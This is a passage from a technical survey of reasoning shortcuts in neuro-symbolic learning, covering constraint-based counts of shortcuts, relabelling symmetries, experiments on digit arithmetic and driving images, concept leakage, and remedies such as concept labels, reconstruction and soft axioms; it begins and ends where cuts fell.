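- The extractor can learn any map, or the designer knows which maps it can learn. Real networks learn some functions much more readily than others, and usually nobody knows exactly which ones are out of reach.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data without errors. It never quite does. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows for limited data, but still requires a model that makes no mistakes on its training labels.

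The impossibility result requires fewer of these assumptions than the guarantee, so messy data are less likely to invalidate it. Constructing a rival extractor requires only the first assumption and a network flexible enough to represent the rival. The theorem about extremal layers also requires the second and third. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that without the third, some hedged solutions are not mixtures of label-preserving maps, so a count of zero may no longer guarantee anything.

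The discouraging results establish only that shortcuts exist, not that training will find one. Having 26 shortcuts and one correct map does not mean that a trained network has a 1 in 27 chance of being right. Some of the 27 maps may be much easier to learn than others, but the formula gives each the same weight.

### Shortcuts as solutions of a constraint problem

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, treats the task as a puzzle in which the solver must assign a concept name to each kind of image so that every constraint is satisfied. The intended reading is one solution, and every other solution is a shortcut. A 2025 paper by He and Li uses a similar formulation to prove that a task is learnable exactly when the puzzle has a single solution.

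In one small example, a model sees images of 0, 1, 2 and 3. It knows only that the readings of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that the readings of 1 and 2 do as well. If the model has to use each digit name once, there are eight solutions, so seven shortcuts. Adding the constraint that it reads 1 correctly leaves two solutions. (The paper says four, which is the count if the model may use a name twice.)

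Most of their analysis requires a reading to use each name once, which makes it a *bijection*. They argue that this requirement loses nothing when checking whether a task is free of shortcuts, though their checking program can also search without it. The four sums in Takemura and Inoue's test suggest that the requirement does lose something. The correct reading is the only bijection that fits the sums, but the two shortcuts described above also fit, and both use some name twice. A check limited to bijections would pass this task as safe, so searching without the restriction seems better for most purposes.

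They also looked for a quick test. A task fails it if exchanging two concept names turns one solution into another, because the task then has a shortcut. Under the bijection requirement, a task must pass this test to be free of shortcuts, but passing isn't sufficient. Suppose a traffic light always goes from red to green to amber and back to red, and the only axiom states this order. A model could classify red as green, green as amber and amber as red. The order would still hold, whereas exchanging any two of the names would reverse it. The task therefore passes the test but has two shortcuts, this rotation and its reverse.

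Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. Anyone can quickly verify a proposed shortcut, but no known method can quickly confirm for every task that there are none, and such a method probably doesn't exist.

### Relabellings and their limits

They then ask which relabellings of the concept names turn every solution into another solution. Two shortcuts that differ only by such a relabelling are arguably the same failure under different names. The idea resembles Putnam's permutation argument, but here the constraints limit which permutations are allowed.

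Their definition applies one relabelling to all the unknowns, so they must share one list of values. It also requires as many unknowns as values. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, notes that none of the four larger benchmarks in their evaluation meets these conditions. CLE4EVR, for example, shows two computer-generated objects, each with one of 2 colours, 3 shapes, 2 materials and 3 sizes. The driving benchmark BDD-OIA has 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, so there are 20 unknowns but only 2 values.

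One could force the definition to fit by numbering the values of every attribute from 0 to 2 and leaving some numbers unused. Xu tried this on a CLE4EVR rule that requires two objects to match in colour, shape and material. Here a solution is instead a combination of concept values that obeys the rule, and there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 of them. Apart from leaving every value unchanged, the only relabelling that works swaps red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star at the same time. This groups the 12 solutions into 6 pairs. There are 66 ways to choose two solutions, and in 60 of them (90.91%) no relabelling turns one into the other. The choice of which shapes to swap is also arbitrary, because listing the shapes in a different order can change which one stays fixed.

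Xu's correction gives each attribute of each object its own relabelling. For instance, exchanging red and blue on both objects keeps their colours matched without changing their shapes. Twenty-four relabellings of this kind preserve the rule, and together they connect all 12 solutions, so the unexplained share falls from 90.91% to 0%. Xu doesn't claim that the counts published by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino are wrong, since their paper doesn't specify how they encoded the benchmarks.

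The corrected definition still leaves open whether objects of the same kind must share a relabelling. If the rule doesn't constrain size, separate relabellings can turn two objects of equal size into objects of different sizes. A network that uses the same extractor for both objects can't make equal sizes different by renaming them, so the appropriate definition depends on how the designer built the extractor. If objects of the same kind must share a relabelling, 44.86% of the pairs of solutions are unrelated, compared with 0% if each object has its own.

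The only way to relabel a yes-or-no concept is to flip it, exchanging yes and no. Xu proves that, for such concepts, relabellings connect all the solutions if and only if the set of solutions is an *affine coset*. One can produce such a set by starting from one solution and applying each flip in a collection, where doing any two of the flips in succession gives a flip that is also in the collection. A quick check is to compute the exclusive-or of any three solutions, position by position. In an affine coset, the result is always a solution.

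The exclusive-or of two bits meets the condition. The solutions for label 1 are 01 and 10. Starting from 01, the collection consists of "flip nothing" and "flip both", and doing "flip both" twice is the same as flipping nothing. "Flip both" turns 01 into 10, the only other solution, and turns 10 back into 01. The same collection connects 00 and 11 for label 0.

"Or" fails because the solutions for "stop" are 01, 10 and 11, and their exclusive-or is 00, which means "go". Flipping the first bit turns 10 into 00, flipping the second turns 01 into 00, and flipping both turns 11 into 00. Every relabelling except "flip nothing" therefore breaks the rule, so no two of the three solutions are related by a relabelling that keeps it.

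The condition works because doing two rule-preserving flips in a row also preserves the rule, so these flips always form a collection of the required kind. If they connect all the solutions, the collection produces exactly the set of solutions from any one of them. Conversely, if such a collection produces the whole set from one solution, each of its flips preserves the set, and for any two solutions, one of its flips leads from the first to the second.

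Each of Xu's relabellings changes the values of one concept, so exchanging the "pedestrian" and "red light" outputs is not among them. Allowing that swap would connect 01 with 10 but leave 11 unconnected to either. The familiar swap therefore accounts for only some of the wrong readings, even for the driving rule.

A rule can meet the condition and still permit many shortcuts. The exclusive-or of three bits meets it for both labels and permits an unrestricted extractor 65,535 shortcuts, while "or" fails it and permits 26. The condition concerns whether the alternatives are copies of one another, which matters for grouping errors or correcting them by renaming. It may also help locate shortcuts, since in Xu's experiments with digit arithmetic the trained models took them only at the one answer where the corrected definition leaves alternatives unexplained.

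## Experiments in which right answers came from wrong concepts

Researchers need experiments to find out which wrong readings a network will learn, because counting the ones a rule permits doesn't show this. They train models mostly on labels alone, using data for which they also know the true concept values, and then compare the learned concepts with the true ones.

### What the experiments measure

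*Label accuracy* is the share of final answers that are right, and *concept accuracy* is the share of concept values that are right. Accuracy can be misleading when a value is rare. If only 5% of images contain a pedestrian, a model that never predicts a pedestrian is 95% accurate on that concept. Many papers therefore report an *F1 score*, which is high only if the model finds most true cases of a value and is usually right when it predicts that value. The model that never predicts a pedestrian has an F1 score of 0 for "pedestrian". A macro-averaged F1 score gives every value equal weight, however rare it is.

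A *confusion matrix* shows which errors a model makes. It has a row for each true value and a column for each predicted value, so a correct model has all its counts on the diagonal. If the model swaps two concepts, their counts move to two cells off the diagonal. If it merges several true values into one, which is called *collapse*, several rows have their counts in the same column. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports a collapse score alongside accuracy and F1 for both labels and concepts.

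Researchers can also test the concepts on a new task, or on combinations that were missing from training. A low concept score is evidence of a reasoning shortcut only if the label score on the original task is high, because a badly trained model also scores low on concepts.

### Digit arithmetic

Marconato and colleagues ran the experiments that established the pattern in 2023. They first used two tasks, the exclusive-or of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of concepts, but only the final answers were labelled. For DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, they trained models from different random starting points until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On exclusive-or, all of these models had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% had done so, respectively. On both tasks, the share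 fell to zero for all three methods when the models had to process each bit or digit separately.

Reading each digit separately is not enough if the training data leave out most combinations. In a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, training covers only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. A model can then misread even digits as odd ones and still get every sum right. For example, it can read 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, since both pairs add up to 12, and misread the other digits to match. A second test used only three digit pairs and asked for either the sum or the product of each pair. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, in percent.

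| Task and method | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| EvenOdd, semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Three pairs, sum, DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs, sum, semantic loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs, sum, Logic Tensor Networks | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs, product, DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Three pairs, product, semantic loss | 100.0 | 76.1 |
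| Three pairs, product, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 78.1 |

A concept score near 0 is much worse than guessing, since a random guess among ten digits is right 10% of the time. The EvenOdd models must have learned to tell the images apart, because they got the sums right, but they gave almost every digit the wrong label. Concept scores were higher for products, but the models trained with the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks still always misread one of the digits.

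More recent methods have the same problem. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) tested *soft grounding*, a 2023 method that searches among the concept values consistent with a label and trains the network towards those to which it already assigns high probability. One task used 4×4 Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits and labelled only as valid or invalid. Over ten runs with 300 training boards, soft grounding classified 75.8% of the boards correctly but only 31.8% of the digits. A variant that kept several candidate solutions for each board did no better, with 74.5% of boards and 27.1% of digits correct.

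The Sudoku rule can't determine which digit is which, because renaming the digits throughout a valid board leaves it valid. There are 24 ways to assign the four names, and a random assignment gets one digit in four right on average, close to the measured scores. But a model whose only mistake was renaming the digits would classify every board correctly, so these models must also have made ordinary recognition errors.

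### Driving images

BDD-OIA is a collection of real dashcam images. The model has to predict which of four actions are allowed: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Each image also has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a red light. Under one rule, a car told to stop must not move forward. Under another, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. Xu checked the published rules and found that "road clear" follows from four of the other concepts, so only 20 are independent.

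Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog here because it guarantees that the predictions obey the rules. They compared it with versions that also learned from concept labels, and with CBM-AUC. CBM-AUC learns the labelled concepts and some unlabelled ones, and connects them to the actions through a learned layer instead of fixed rules.

| Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
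| DeepProbLog, action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concepts trained first, then fixed | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The model with the worst concepts had the best label score, so a team that compared only label scores would choose it. Its confusion matrices showed collapse even on the training images. For some actions, it gave every scene the same concept values.

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and a perfect score, because even the models trained on concept labels scored only about 60. Some of those labels are wrong, especially the ones relevant to turning left, where annotators often marked a concept as absent when the action required it. The loss plausibly due to shortcuts is therefore closer to 21 points than to 61.

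### The rsbench suite

By 2024, tasks with known shortcuts were scattered across different papers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, combined five of them with three new ones in a suite called *rsbench*, which also supplies the rules and code for scoring concepts. Most of the tasks come with a generator or ready-made data for testing a model on unfamiliar combinations. The suite includes EvenOdd and BDD-OIA, as well as the following:

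- MNMath asks for the results of several equations between handwritten digits. A model that has seen 3 and 4 only as 3 + 4 = 7 can swap them, and will then get 2 × 3 + 4 wrong.
- MNLogic shows images of zeros and ones and asks whether they satisfy a randomly generated formula.
- Kand-Logic shows groups of coloured shapes and asks whether all groups follow the same pattern, such as containing exactly two objects of one colour. Here a model can confuse shape with colour.
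- CLE4EVR shows computer-generated objects and asks whether at least two of them match in certain attributes.
- SDD-OIA has the same kind of rules as BDD-OIA but uses artificial traffic scenes, so researchers can control what appears in them.

Bortolotti and colleagues concluded from their own tests that obtaining good concepts was far from solved, both for neuro-symbolic models and for ordinary networks.

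In 2026, Xu trained models on a version of CLE4EVR whose rule required two objects to match in colour, shape and material. The training labels gave only the answer, "match" or "no match". The models received artificial feature vectors instead of images, with enough noise to make errors common. On 30,000 new scenes with matching objects, the models gave the right answer but got at least one attribute wrong 20,223 times, about two thirds of the total. The result was almost the same whether the two objects shared their networks or had separate ones. A model that picked at random among the 12 combinations allowed by the rule would get at least one attribute wrong in 92% of cases, so the models had learned a little about the attributes.

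For Kand-Logic, Galván-López and colleagues report scores for two methods that had one labelled example of each concept. The method that uses the semantic loss got 91.5% of the concepts and 83.8% of the labels right, and their own method got 90.3% and 81.6%. Label accuracy was lower because each label depends on the shapes and colours of several objects. The macro-averaged concept F1 scores were 81.8% and 79.2%, below the concept accuracies, so both methods had more trouble with some concept values than with others.

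### When one factor hides the other

Xu's main experiment tested where shortcuts occur when the training data don't favour them. Xu used the semantic loss to train networks on pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum or their product. The 6,000 training pairs were drawn at random from all the digits. Xu trained ten models for each task, and every one got more than 99.8% of its training labels right. Xu then tested each model on the same 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 possible combinations. The table adds up the results for ten models. In the last two rows, each digit position had its own network.

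| Task | Both digits right | Digits wrong, answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Sum, separate networks | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Product, separate networks | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

Forty-nine answers, 17 sums and 32 products, can come from more than one pair of digits. For all of these except the product 0, the relabellings in Xu's theory connect all the pairs that give the answer. All 94 shortcuts occurred at the product 0, in all ten models. The models took no shortcuts at the other 48 answers in 34,800 tests. Passing Xu's test still allows shortcuts, but only ones that are relabellings. The one shortcut for sums in the table was a relabelling, in which a model read 2 + 7 as 7 + 2.

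Any number multiplied by zero is zero, so the model can misread the other factor and still get the right product. In 66 of the 94 cases, the model recognised the zero but mistook the other digit for a different non-zero digit, as when it read 7 and 0 as 2 and 0. In another 26, it read the other digit as a second zero. In the last two, both digits were zeros and the model misread one of them.

The training loss also provides little correction in this situation. If a and b are the probabilities that the first and second digits are zeros, the probability that the product is 0 is

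1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is the formula for "pedestrian or red light". If a is 0.99 and b is 0.3, the probability is 0.993 and the slope of the loss with respect to b is only about −0.01. Once the network assigns a high probability to one digit being zero, the label "0" has almost no effect on its prediction for the other digit.

Xu then changed the multiplication rule so that 7 took over the role of zero, and trained ten new models. They produced 33 shortcuts, all at the answer 7. Where the shortcuts occur therefore depends on which value hides the other factor, not on the shape of a handwritten zero.

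But the location alone is weak evidence about optimisation, as Xu points out. A model can misread one digit and still get the right answer when the product is 0, but for any other product it has to misread both digits in ways that cancel out, such as reading 3 × 4 as 2 × 6. Xu simulated models that misread each digit independently, at the rates measured for the trained models, and 99.9% of the simulated shortcuts also occurred at the product 0.

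The trained models took an average of 9.4 shortcuts each, compared with the 6.2 that the simulation predicted, and all ten exceeded the prediction. Xu suspects that training caused the excess, because the loss barely corrects a digit next to a zero, but doesn't claim to have established this.

The network reads each image without access to its partner, so a 0 can't make the 4 next to it harder to read. The excess probably has a simpler source, the particular images that happened to be next to zeros in the test set, which all ten models shared. Three unusually hard images would be enough to produce it. Two other results support this explanation. The models for which 7 was the hiding value took only 3.3 shortcuts each. And when Xu supplied correct digit labels for a quarter of the training pairs with product 0, the total didn't fall (101, compared with 94).

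The experiment still shows that training may rarely produce the shortcuts a rule permits. The rules allowed alternative readings at 49 answers, but the models with a shared network used them at only one. A stricter definition, in which both digits must share one relabelling, rules out alternative readings at twelve more answers, including the sum 2, because no shared relabelling turns 1 + 1 into 0 + 2. None of the twelve produced a shortcut in 12,000 tests. The shortcuts that did occur were also isolated errors by models that read about 97% of the pairs correctly. The EvenOdd models misread nearly every digit because their training data allowed a consistent set of wrong names, whereas no such set fits the products of all digit pairs.

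### Correct concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models learn from concept labels, so their concept values are usually much better. But they can have a different problem, *leakage*, in which a unit has the right value for its concept but also carries unrelated information. Two groups reported this in 2021, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image affected each concept unit, and found that a unit could be accurate without relying only on features of its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the part of the model that predicts the label can use continuous concept values to get information about other concepts or the label itself.

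Suppose a model has a unit for "young" and has to predict whether a photograph shows a man. The unit outputs 0.9 for young men, 0.7 for young women, 0.3 for older men and 0.1 for older women. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit always classifies age correctly, but its exact value also reveals the person's sex. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a similar case, in which a model improves its prediction of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit.

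Researchers define leakage using *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For a concept C, its learned value Ĉ and the label Y, there is *task leakage* if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, if men and women are equally common and age is unrelated to sex, the right side is 0 bits and the left side is 1 bit, the most possible for a yes-or-no label. *Inter-concept leakage* is the same inequality with another concept in place of Y. With real data, estimates of these quantities depend on the tool used. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable its measure was, and tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

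*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the most recent measurements here and compares four designs. CBM is the basic concept bottleneck model. CEM and ProbCBM represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, and ECBM scores combinations of inputs, concepts and labels. The figures are averages of the extra information in the learned concepts, and 0 means no leakage.

| Model | Extra information about the label | Extra information about other concepts |
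|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These scores come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. The higher scores for CEM and ProbCBM agree with *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which warns that vector representations tend to increase leakage. ECBM predicts the label from the image without having to go through the concepts, so its near-zero score isn't a sign of better concepts.

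Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. If the concept list for animals leaves out "scales", a model restricted to the listed concepts can't reliably recognise reptiles. In tests on bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when the concept list was short. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that people can still improve a leaky model's answers by correcting its concepts, if training prepares it for such corrections. This is a good reason to tolerate leakage in a model built mainly for accuracy. It doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer, because part of the reason is in a unit labelled as a different concept. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept list prevents a full explanation even without leakage.

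### What goes wrong when people rely on the concepts

The usual example of harm is a self-driving ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. Its concept extractor classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. Marconato and colleagues introduced the example in 2023 as an illustration, and later papers repeat it.

Of the 26 shortcuts that fit the driving rule, 15 are dangerous in this way. They turn off the "pedestrian" output in at least one kind of scene that contains a pedestrian, and would send the ambulance towards that person. The other 11 always report the pedestrian, although 8 of them make the ambulance stop at red lights when nobody is there. All 26 score perfectly on the original task, so the score can't show which kind a car has learned.

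The closest measured result comes from Galván-López and colleagues, who trained models on EvenOdd and tested them on pairs with one even and one odd digit, which were left out of training. They tested soft grounding and the two methods that learn from one labelled example of each concept.

| Method | Digits right | Sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| Semantic loss with labelled examples | 85.4% | 73.8% |
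| Galván-López's method | 96.4% | 93.0% |

If a model reads each digit correctly with probability d, it reads both correctly with probability d². This predicts accuracies of 7%, 73% and 93% on the sums, close to those measured, so the models did about as well on new combinations as their concepts allowed. Soft grounding did no better than guessing among the 19 possible sums. Some of its failure may come from poor training rather than a shortcut, because these figures don't show whether it got the training sums right.

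Similar problems can arise in *continual learning*, where a model learns a series of tasks and keeps its concepts from one to the next. Marconato and others first described reasoning shortcuts in this setting, and EvenOdd suits it because a model can learn the even digits first and the odd ones later. In a hypothetical case, a model learns to label 4s as 9s during the first task. When real 9s appear in the second, it must either stop reading 4s as 9s or misread the 9s too. Marconato and colleagues warn more generally in their 2026 overview that models with badly grounded concepts may behave erratically when the data change.

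Formal verification can fail without anyone noticing. In another hypothetical case, a verifier has to prove that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The verifier has no independent access to the road, so it proves that the vehicle stops whenever the "pedestrian" output is on. That proof would be valid for the ambulance with swapped concepts, but the ambulance could still hit someone. Marra and colleagues point out more generally that a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the symbols in the specification have the same meaning in the model as they do for the user.

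Explanations have the same weakness. When the hypothetical car with swapped concepts stops for a child and reports a red light, the report is accurate about the reasoning layer, which derived "stop" from "red light", but wrong about what was on the road. In the BDD-OIA test, DeepProbLog obeyed every traffic rule, but any reason it gave for an action would have come from concepts with an F1 score of 39.4%.

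## Ways to tie learned concepts to their intended meaning

A model can learn fewer wrong concepts if the rules are stricter, the data carry more information about the concepts, the network can represent fewer wrong ones, or the training objective penalises some of the wrong ones. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview compares ten remedies of these kinds. The most effective ones need extra labels, and the less demanding ones leave some shortcuts in place.

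### Stricter rules and additional tasks

An extra axiom can break the symmetry between two concepts. The overview's version of the driving task also has a "green light" concept, and it suggests the axiom that red and green lights never appear together. When a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, a model that reports the pedestrian as a red light would then report red and green at once, which the axiom forbids. But a flexible extractor can get around this by turning off its "green light" output in that scene. The car still stops and every axiom holds, so the new axiom helps only if something else ties "green light" to green lights. This remedy needs an expert but no labels, and sometimes it isn't available, because nobody can add axioms to the rule for sums without changing what a sum is. Marconato and colleagues list no test of it on any benchmark.

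A second task that uses the same concepts has a similar effect. Suppose the training data also include emergencies, in which an ambulance goes exactly when there is no pedestrian, and the extractor treats emergencies like any other scene. A red light without a pedestrian means "stop" in ordinary traffic and "go" in an emergency. No other combination gives that pair of answers, so the extractor has to recognise it. The two combinations with a pedestrian give "stop" in both tasks, so the extractor can still mix them up with each other. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps, of which 3 are shortcuts, compared with 26 originally. All three report the pedestrian correctly.

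The choice of tasks affects whether a model learns the intended concepts. In an example from the overview, a model sees the digit pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). If it has to predict each sum and whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Predicting the sum and the product instead rules out that reading, but the model can still swap 4 and 5, because this changes neither 4 + 5 nor 4 × 5. Marconato and colleagues are therefore not quite right to claim that these two tasks leave only the correct reading. Adding a third pair that shares digits with the others, such as (4, 2), would rule out such swaps.

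In a 2023 experiment with three digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's concept F1 score was 0.0% when it learned only sums, 37.6% when it learned only products and 99.8% when it learned both. Training on two tasks requires a full set of labels for each, and someone has to find a suitable second task.

### Labels for some of the concepts

Concept labels act on the meaning directly. Marconato and colleagues extended their counting formula to cover them in 2023. As before, n(y) combinations lead to label y, but annotators have now labelled all the concepts for k(y) of them. Under the same assumptions, the number of maps that fit is

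Π n(y)^(n(y) − k(y)), multiplied over all labels y

For the driving rule, three combinations lead to "stop", so labelling k of them leaves 3^(3 − k) maps. Labelling one, two or three therefore leaves 9, 3 or 1 maps, of which 8, 2 or 0 are shortcuts. The count is the same whichever combinations are labelled, but listing the maps shows that some concept labels protect pedestrians better than others.

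| Combinations with concept labels | Shortcuts left | Shortcuts that miss a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26 | 15 |
| red light only | 8 | 5 |
| pedestrian only | 8 | 3 |
| both together | 8 | 3 |
| red light only, and one of the other two | 2 | 1 |
| pedestrian only, and both together | 2 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

A team that can label only two combinations is therefore best off labelling the two with a pedestrian. Labelling only scenes that contain both objects would not rule out the familiar swap, because a swapped extractor also turns on both outputs for those scenes.

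Labelling every combination of concepts soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. Fewer concept labels are needed if the network processes each object separately, because what it learns from one combination then carries over to others. The labels must also be correct. Wrong annotations are one reason DeepProbLog's concept F1 score on BDD-OIA reached only 60.5% with concept labels.

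*Prototypes* need far fewer concept labels. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's 2025 method, annotators supply a few examples of each concept, the network turns each example into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the concept's prototype. The network then assigns concepts to a new image according to its distance from each prototype, and an extra loss term trains it to classify the labelled examples correctly. If the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example of each reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept supervision does. Galván-López and colleagues' method, which read 96.4% of the digits in the new EvenOdd pairs, also learns from one example per concept. But in Marconato and colleagues' comparison, prototypes did not remove all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, where a pedestrian in a crowded street may take up only a few pixels.

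### Labels from other models, and human checks

A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, could supply concept labels cheaply. A program would show it each dashcam image and ask whether there is a pedestrian. Two sets of tests from 2025, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* and in work by Wüst and colleagues, found that such models get some basic visual concepts wrong, even though matching huge numbers of images to their captions probably requires telling colours and shapes apart. Newer models may do better, but a team would still need some human labels to find out. Consistent mistakes are the most dangerous kind. If the vision-language model always labels cyclists as pedestrians, the network trained on those labels will learn that "pedestrian" includes cyclists.

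In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) propose training a model in stages, with people checking its concepts between stages. A user attaches logical predicates to the network's outputs or internal representations and queries it with formulas. In one example, the user queries whether people from different groups with the same risk get the same outcome. The user then accepts or rejects a revision of the model, and the accepted formulas become constraints in the next stage, which uses Logic Tensor Networks.

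They expect this to reduce reasoning shortcuts because it brings the model's concepts closer to human interpretations, as measured by how well the formulas hold. But a model with swapped concepts satisfies the driving rule perfectly, so that measure can't detect a shortcut. The human check could detect one if the person looks at images for which the "red light" concept is on and sees pedestrians in them. The person is then supplying concept labels, and working in stages lets the team find the mistake before building on it.

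### Separate processing of each object

An extractor that processes both digits of a sum together can output them in the wrong order without changing the sum. Processing one image at a time prevents this and requires no extra labels. It removed every shortcut from Marconato and colleagues' models for three-bit exclusive-or and complete digit addition.

Separate processing is harder to apply to a dashcam image, because someone has to draw boxes around the objects or an object detector has to find them, and the detector's mistakes then enter the training data. It also can't stop a network from giving one object the wrong name every time, as the EvenOdd models did.

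### Objectives that work against collapse

A *reconstruction* penalty adds a second network, the decoder, which redraws the input from the concept values and additional values for style. If the extractor gives a pedestrian and a red light the same concept values, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right one, and the loss goes up. The penalty therefore removes shortcuts that merge different situations. For the driving rule, the three "stop" combinations must have different outputs, which leaves 3! = 6 maps, 5 of which are shortcuts.

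The swap is one of those five. A swapped extractor outputs "red light" for every scene that contains only a pedestrian, so the decoder learns to draw a pedestrian whenever it receives "red light". The picture is correct because the decoder learns the same code as the extractor and doesn't use the English names. Marconato and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a three-bit exclusive-or model, which reconstructed its input perfectly from the wrong concepts.

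Reconstruction is still useful when combined with concept labels. For the driving rule, labelling one "stop" combination then leaves 1 shortcut instead of 8, and labelling two leaves none. A team can also correct a pure renaming after training by comparing the outputs with a few labelled images. However, reconstruction makes the model larger and harder to train. In real street scenes, the decoder may also need object outlines to separate a pedestrian from the background.

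An *entropy* term requires fewer resources. It averages the concept predictions over a batch of images and rewards the model for using all the values equally often. This discourages collapse, but it also pushes the model towards frequencies that may be wrong. For example, if pedestrians appear in 5% of images, the term still rewards the model for reporting them in half. On BDD-OIA, the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 39.4% to 48.1% and slightly improved its label F1 score.

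*Contrastive learning* trains the network to give the same concepts to two altered copies of one image, and different concepts to different images. It discourages merging concepts and doesn't need a decoder. The alterations must not change the concept, as rotating a digit too far can. The method also has difficulty when there are few concept combinations, because many pairs of different images then show the same combination. Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results for contrastive learning as a remedy for shortcuts.

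Their 2023 experiments on EvenOdd show how much these remedies depend on one another. The table gives concept F1 scores in percent for models that all processed the digits separately.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
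| reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single addition was enough for any method. Entropy and concept labels worked well together for two methods, probably because entropy made the model use all ten digit names while the labels tied some of them to the right digits. Reconstruction also discourages merging, but combining it with labels did almost nothing for the same two methods. The counts cover solutions with the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the semantic loss benefited less because its separate label layer gives the model more freedom.

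### Axioms as soft evidence about hidden concepts

Adding an axiom is risky if the axiom has exceptions. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, give each extra axiom a weight, so that breaking it makes a combination of concepts less probable instead of impossible. They multiply the network's probability for a combination c by

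exp(−β Σ λⱼ vⱼ(c)), summed over the extra axioms j

Here vⱼ(c) is 0 if c satisfies axiom j and at most 1 if it doesn't, λⱼ is the weight of axiom j, and β sets the overall strength of the axioms. Axioms that the task guarantees, such as "each image shows exactly one digit", must still hold without exception.

Song and Hoehndorf illustrate this with a red and a green light, where the car stops exactly when there is a red light. The extra axiom rules out both lights being on at once. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for red and 0.4 for green, and βλ is 1, so breaking the axiom multiplies a probability by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

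| Red | Green | Network's probability | After weighting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.06 | 0.06 | go |
| yes | no | 0.54 | 0.54 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.04 | 0.04 | go |
| yes | yes | 0.36 | 0.13 | stop |

The weighted values for "stop" add up to 0.67 and all four add up to 0.77, so the probability of stopping is 0.67/0.77 = 0.87. Training minimises −ln 0.87. Lowering the "green light" output reduces this loss. With the semantic loss alone, the probability of stopping would be 0.9 whatever the value of "green light", so that output would get no correction.

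The correction disappears once the network's outputs are certain. If it outputs 1 for both lights, the only remaining combination breaks the axiom, but the penalty appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so the loss is zero. Soft axioms can therefore steer a network away from a shortcut only while its outputs are still uncertain, a limit Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge.

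In return, the method tolerates small mistakes in the axioms. If a mistake changes each combination's total penalty by at most ε, its log-probability under the axioms changes by at most 2βε. By contrast, a single wrong absolute axiom can assign probability zero to something that actually occurs, and the network then learns nothing from examples of it.

The method needs the same kind of sum over concept combinations as the semantic loss, and uses knowledge compilation to compute it. Song and Hoehndorf tested it on four small tasks:

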